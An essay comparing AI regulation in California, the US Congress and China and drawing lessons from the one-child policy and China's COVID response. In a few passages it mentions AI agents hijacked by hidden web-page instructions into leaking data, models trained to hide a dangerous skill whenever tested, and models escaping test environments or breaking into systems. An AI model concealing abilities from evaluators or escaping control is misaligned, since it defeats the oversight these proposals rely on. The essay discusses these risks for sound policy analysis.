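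California passed its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, and its law on frontier AI, SB 53, within a few weeks of each other in 2025. SB 53 applies to developers with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has been in force since January 2026. It doesn't let the state block a release, and each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

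The three federal proposals of late 2026 would go further on catastrophic harm. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how officials would block them.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
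| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Depends on how quickly and well officials can test |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Only a discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rules for AI companions while the federal government tested frontier models. Americans would have two regulators with different skills. Some of their work would be duplicated, but if one failed, the other could still function.

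### Lawsuits or detailed rules

Singer and Sheehan suggest liability for continuing harms to individuals and detailed technical rules for larger threats. California's approach roughly matches this, although SB 53 relies on disclosure rather than detailed rules. China does almost the reverse, with detailed, binding rules on AI companions and voluntary guidance on catastrophic risk.

The suggestion works well at the extremes. Families have already sued over deaths linked to chatbots, but no company could pay for a pandemic. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest ever and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster of that size, selling the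 entire company at its IPO valuation would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

For harms between the everyday and the catastrophic, the choice of policy tool should depend less on the size of the harm than on whether the two conditions for liability are met: the cause can be proved, and the company can pay.

| Harm | Could victims prove the cause? | Could the company pay? | Best main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
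| A suicide after long conversations with a companion | Sometimes, from the transcript | Yes | Lawsuits, with basic safety rules |
| A slight rise in loneliness among millions of users | Almost never | Yes | A regulator that measures loneliness |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | Often, from computer logs | Usually | Lawsuits and compulsory incident reports |
| An AI-assisted pandemic | Perhaps | No | Tests and limits before release |
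| Full loss of control | There may be no court to ask | No | Tests and limits before release |

Two rows go against the suggestion. Lawsuits are nearly useless against loneliness, even though it is a continuing harm to individuals. A break-in by an AI agent belongs to the larger threat of loss of control, but the victim may be a company with good lawyers and a complete record of what happened. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new loss-of-control lawsuits against AI companies, so courts will soon have a chance to show how they handle such cases. The SAFE AI Act would make these cases easier to win. A company that has to pay for small escapes has a strong reason to prevent later ones, which might be large.

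China has a form of liability too. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a person harmed by generative AI software has to show that the provider was at fault. But according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary says that developers of more autonomous systems owe a greater duty of care, and the court is stricter about robots than about software. Frameworks like TC260's could become more important, since a judge has to decide what a careful developer would have done and may look for published guidance.

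One weakness of detailed rules is that regulators have to know what to require. They can define a two-hour reminder precisely, but nobody can yet specify a test that would prove a model won't escape human control, and a company that passes a bad test may stop looking for problems. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes using terrorism insurance as a model. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could ask them to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer's estimate might be badly wrong, but premiums based on it would make a developer pay for some of its risks before a disaster rather than after.

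### Shared skills and crowded-out attention

The best argument for a single system is that regulators need some of the same things to deal with everyday and catastrophic harms. They need to know which models exist, who runs them and whom to call when something goes wrong. The CAC has all of this information because companies must register their services with it. It can also get companies to act within weeks, as the withdrawal of user-made characters in July 2026 showed.

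China's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, shows how existing institutions can handle a new risk. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security soon published a guide to using it safely. TC260 then drafted detailed advice on installing and removing it. These bodies had spent years dealing with ordinary software flaws, and their experience helped because an agent's flaws were often similar. That experience would help less with a model that deceives its testers.

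TC260 also set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 that deals with both everyday and catastrophic risks. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, runs Shanghai AI Lab, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and has used the British government's testing software to do so. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". More than 350 people from over 200 organisations came to its May meeting to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

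But TC260's six priorities for 2026 lean towards immediate problems. They include AI companions, data protection, safeguards and agents, and none is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute that tests AI, has a similar record. It released a broad set of safety tests in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered only false statements and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The tests it announced for the first half of the year still covered only part of that list.

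Everyday harms can take up a regulator's time and leave little for catastrophic ones, even if nobody chose that priority. Companies filed 302 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 2024. If the CAC had 50 testers who split their time equally among those services, and ten of the services ran on frontier models, those ten would together get less time than two full-time testers could provide. Complaints would shift even more time toward everyday harms, such as those parents report from AI companions, because people don't complain about attacks that haven't happened.

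Britain avoids the problem by having its AI Security Institute (AISI) work almost entirely on catastrophic harms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI systems now match or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields, so the institute's testers need considerable expertise. The drawback is that a specialist body can lose touch with how people use AI at home. A sensible compromise would be one register of models and one incident-reporting system, with separate teams and budgets for everyday and catastrophic harms. CnAISDA's members already have much of the expertise that the catastrophic-harms team would need, but CnAISDA lacks the budget and the authority.

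### How to tell whether capacity transfers

The clearest sign that the rules cover catastrophic harms would be a model that Chinese regulators delayed or changed because it failed a test for dangerous abilities. The new export registration gives them a chance to do this with every major open release. If dozens of models pass through without officials asking for a change, either the models are all safe or officials aren't checking them. Published test results that name the models would help outsiders tell which.

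Regulators could also test whether inspectors who usually audit companion chatbots and political content can find dangerous skills that a model conceals. Researchers would make 20 copies of an open-weight model and train ten of them to hide a dangerous skill whenever they detect a test. The inspectors and a team of specialists from Shanghai AI Lab would each examine all 20 copies for two weeks, without knowing which ten had been trained this way. If the inspectors found eight of the ten and the specialists found nine, with few false alarms, one team could probably do both kinds of audit. If the inspectors found only two, they would have learned little about deception from their work on chatbots.

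Concordia's scores offer a third check. If TC260's planned standard on agent safety takes effect, Chinese models' scores on loss of control should start to improve faster than those of American models, which the standard doesn't cover. Researchers should also track inspections under the companion rules over the same period. If these fell as frontier testing grew, that would suggest the CAC had moved staff from one harm to the other instead of gaining the capacity to manage both.

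## How centralised states handled past long-term and emergency risks

Leaders who face no election can accept losses today for a benefit in thirty years, and they can lock down a city overnight. People who favour central command over AI often cite both abilities. China's government restricted births in pursuit of long-term goals and locked down cities to contain COVID-19.

### The one-child policy

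From 1980 the Chinese government tried to limit most couples to one child, largely because of a forecast. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) describes how missile scientists led by Song Jian applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to the country's population. They presented six computer projections at a conference in 1979. Defence scientists had enormous prestige, and their models prevailed over the more cautious work of social scientists.

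*Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that Song's group claimed China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. China already had nearly 1 billion people, so the group wanted women to have closer to one child than two. Such a model can mislead even if its calculations are correct, because the modellers have to assume how many children people will want decades later.

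At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility between 1970 and the mid-2010s came before the one-child policy. During the 1970s campaign for "later, longer, fewer" births, the average number of children per woman fell from almost six to 2.7 or 2.8. That campaign was also coercive, and some local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles. Guo and colleagues cite one estimate that government enforcement caused about half of the 1970s fall, and another that it caused about 30%.

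The one-child policy greatly increased the coercion. In 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility fluctuated for most of the decade. It fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 in the early 1990s, after the government introduced a "one-vote veto", which barred local officials who missed their birth targets from promotion, however well they did at everything else. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the veto explains nearly half of the fall in the 1990s, so commands worked once officials' careers depended on them.

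Chinese officials have credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace the claim to an internal study that extended the 1950–1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line to 1998. The study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970, and officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total. The projection put China's 1998 birth rate at 28 per 1,000 people. In 16 countries that had started from similar rates, the average had fallen to 22 without compulsory limits.

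*Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) used other countries' data to construct a "synthetic China" without the policy, and found that fertility would have followed a very similar path under the milder rules of the 1970s. In a *Formal comment*, the demographer Daniel Goodkind objects that the study switches to a new comparison in 1979, and so never explains the gap that remained between China and the 16 comparison countries. If the whole gap is due to birth planning, China had about 520 million fewer people by 2015, roughly 400 million of them because of the one-child policy. But China's economy grew unusually fast, which would probably have reduced births faster than in those countries anyway. The policy's effect was therefore probably much smaller than 400 million, though nobody has settled how much smaller.

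### Why the reversal came late

Surveys in China in 1991 and 1992 put fertility at 1.65 and then 1.52 children per woman. Most experts didn't believe the figures were that low. Parents could be fined for extra births and local officials could lose promotions over them, so both had reasons to hide babies. The government settled on an estimate of about 1.8. In 2004 the demographer Zhigang Guo argued that fertility had dropped below 1.5 by the late 1990s, but most of his colleagues disagreed, and an official report in 2007 still warned of a rebound. Later census data supported him. Guo and colleagues conclude that the government changed its birth policy more than ten years too late.

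Another bad forecast then slowed the change. A research team estimated that if every couple could have two children, annual births would peak at almost 50 million, so in 2013 the government extended permission only to couples in which one partner was an only child. When it let all couples have two children in 2016, births rose from 16.5 million to about 18 million. *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* (Fang and Liu, 2026) estimates that the change added 0.023 births per eligible woman over two years, or one for every 43 women.

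Births have since fallen, to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, but many young adults grew up as only children and want small families themselves. People aged 65 and over made up 5.6% of the population in 1990 and 15.9% in 2025.

The one-child policy can't be the only cause of China's low fertility, because South Korea has even lower fertility and never imposed a legal limit on births. South Korea was also slow to change course. It kept its policy of reducing births until 1996, 13 years after its fertility fell below replacement and nine years after it became a democracy. China took about twice as long to change course and used far more force.

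### COVID-19 in China

On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness. The city announced no new cases for well over a week that month, while local and provincial politicians held their annual meetings. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an online system that let hospitals report outbreaks directly to the national authorities. But Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials, who held cases back. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information. On 20 January the government confirmed that the virus spread between people, and three days later it locked down Wuhan.

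China's response over the next two years is the best evidence for central command. Mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns kept infections very low while the virus killed millions of people elsewhere. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses web searches for mourning and funeral terms to estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died in the 35 months to November 2022. Huang and colleagues warn that their figures may be imprecise.

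The Chinese government made poor use of the time it gained from zero-COVID. It had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but two doses of one of its main vaccines cut deaths among the over-80s by only about 55%, even before Omicron. It refused to authorise foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, and by late November 2022 only about 40% of over-80s had received a booster. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2022 modelling study that projected 1.55 million deaths from an uncontrolled Omicron wave and recommended reopening in stages.

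Instead, after street protests against lockdowns, the government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December, at the start of winter. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. Officials reported roughly 81,000 deaths by the end of January, but counted only deaths in hospital. Fung and colleagues reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times.

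| Evidence | Total deaths | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches, over three months | 2.91 million | 2.20 million | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries, urban residents only | Not reported | Not reported | 0.92 million (range 0.43 to 1.45 million) |
| Household survey | 2.70 million | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| Web searches and obituaries, ages 30 and over | 3.17 million | 1.30 million | 1.87 million (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) |

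The estimates differ more on how many people would have died anyway than on how many did die. All four relied on indirect evidence because the researchers had no national death records, and Fung and colleagues rate them all at high risk of bias. In *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a model of how the virus spread to estimate that 1.41 million people died. Another projection gave only 153,000 to 249,000 deaths in its main scenario.

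By Huang and colleagues' figures, China still saved a net 767,000 lives over the whole period. Using the highest estimate of deaths during the exit instead gives a net loss of about 390,000 lives, though combining two methods like this is crude. Both results compare deaths in China with those in normal years, not with the deaths the virus would have caused in 2020 without controls. Even the highest estimate for the exit is about 0.13% of China's population, whereas the United States lost more than 0.3% of its own. New Zealand also kept the virus out, but it vaccinated most adults before letting the virus spread and had almost no excess deaths by the end of 2022. It is a small island country, so its approach would have been much harder in China.

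### Why bad news travels slowly

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Elected leaders have a strong reason to prevent starvation, and a free press tells them where it is happening. China had neither protection during its famine of 1958 to 1961. Sen notes that exaggerated harvest reports led the authorities to believe, at the height of the famine, that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

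Punishing bad news makes even honest reports hard to believe. Suppose reports pass through four levels of government, and officials at each level remove 20% of the bad news to protect themselves. The leadership hears about only 41% of the problem. If it learns to expect this and scales every report up, it will turn an honest report of 100 cases into 244. Something similar happened with China's birth figures. Experts knew that people hid births, so they adjusted the low figures upwards and rejected numbers that were close to the truth.

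The leadership can still act quickly once it accepts there is a problem, as it did in Wuhan. It may also act quickly on a false belief and take years to discover the mistake.

A free press does much less about harms that build up quietly. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that, because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. China had almost halved deaths among children under five between 1950 and 1970 through vaccination, better hygiene and basic rural care. Indian newspapers ran headlines about starvation but rarely about everyday undernourishment. Journalists would probably be just as slow to notice a small rise in average loneliness.

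### Democracies' failures

Leaders in democracies also hide bad news. In early 2020 President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, and later that he liked to play it down. In January 2021 New York's attorney general found that the state might have undercounted COVID-19 deaths among nursing-home residents by as much as 50%. She belonged to the governor's party, but she could publish the finding because she was elected independently of him. The correction came within a year, although this was too late for many families.

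Democracies have also forced people not to have children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Elections did little to protect the victims, many of whom were poor, disabled or confined to institutions. In India, Indira Gandhi's government sterilised more than 6 million people in one year after suspending elections and censoring the press. Voters removed her in 1977, less than two years after the suspension began, and the campaign largely ended. Elections therefore seem to check coercion best when it affects a large part of the electorate.

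### State capacity and type of regime

People who compare only a few countries can decide in advance which type of regime looks better, for example by choosing China and the United States or New Zealand and Iran. Larger studies try to separate the effects of regime type from those of state capacity, but they first have to account for governments that misreport deaths.

*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. Autocracies seemed to do better than democracies only in the official figures. In the 93 countries with the most reliable data, the gap between excess and official deaths was about 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people per month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic. Democracies had somewhat fewer excess deaths, but the difference was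 only marginally significant, and not significant in the full sample of 158 countries. Countries with more effective governments had fewer excess deaths in both samples. However, the study adjusts for reported infections, which governments can also misreport.

Capacity and democracy may also strengthen each other. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, found no clear overall link between democracy and actual deaths in up to 175 countries. But among countries with capable states, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies and reported them more accurately. Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found lower excess mortality in countries with higher democracy scores. Their democracy score includes how well the government functions, however, so it can't separate the effect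 of democracy from that of capacity.

State capacity also matters within a single democracy. *State capacity and COVID-19 responses* compares American states and finds that pandemic rules significantly reduced death rates only in those with higher capacity.

Experts' ratings of pandemic preparedness did little to predict how countries fared against COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and each other more and where there was less corruption. If the link is causal, raising people's trust in each other to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have cut infections by about 40%. A government that hides deaths may therefore lose some of the cooperation it needs in the next emergency.

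None of these studies is an experiment, and it is hard to separate the effects of how a country is governed from those of its wealth, age structure and geography. The studies give good reason to want a capable state, but not to think it has to be autocratic.

### What carries over to AI

The reporting problem applies most clearly to the spread of AI. Provincial officials who need to meet the AI+ plan's targets have a reason to hide AI agents' failures, much as officials under the one-vote veto had a reason to hide births. Companies in any country may also hide a model's escape from its test environment, because disclosing it could lead to lawsuits or a halt order. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, so regulators hear about dangers before a crash.

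Frontier AI is easier for a government to monitor than births because only a few companies build it. China's government relied on layers of officials to learn what hundreds of millions of couples had decided, but it can send its own inspectors into a handful of AI laboratories. It can also hear complaints faster, as the Cyberspace Administration of China did when companies objected to its draft rules on generative AI. Parents had no comparable influence over birth quotas.

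AI also changes much faster than a population. China's mistaken fertility estimate lasted for more than a decade, and AI developers could release dozens of new models in that time. Hidden births eventually show up in school enrolments and later censuses, but if a model hides a dangerous ability, there may be no record of it until the model uses it.

China's exit from zero-COVID is also a warning for anyone who wants to pause AI development. The lockdowns gave the government almost three years to prepare, but many of the oldest people were still poorly protected when the restrictions ended. A government that halts AI training should decide at the start what safety work has to be finished before training resumes, and check that someone is doing it.
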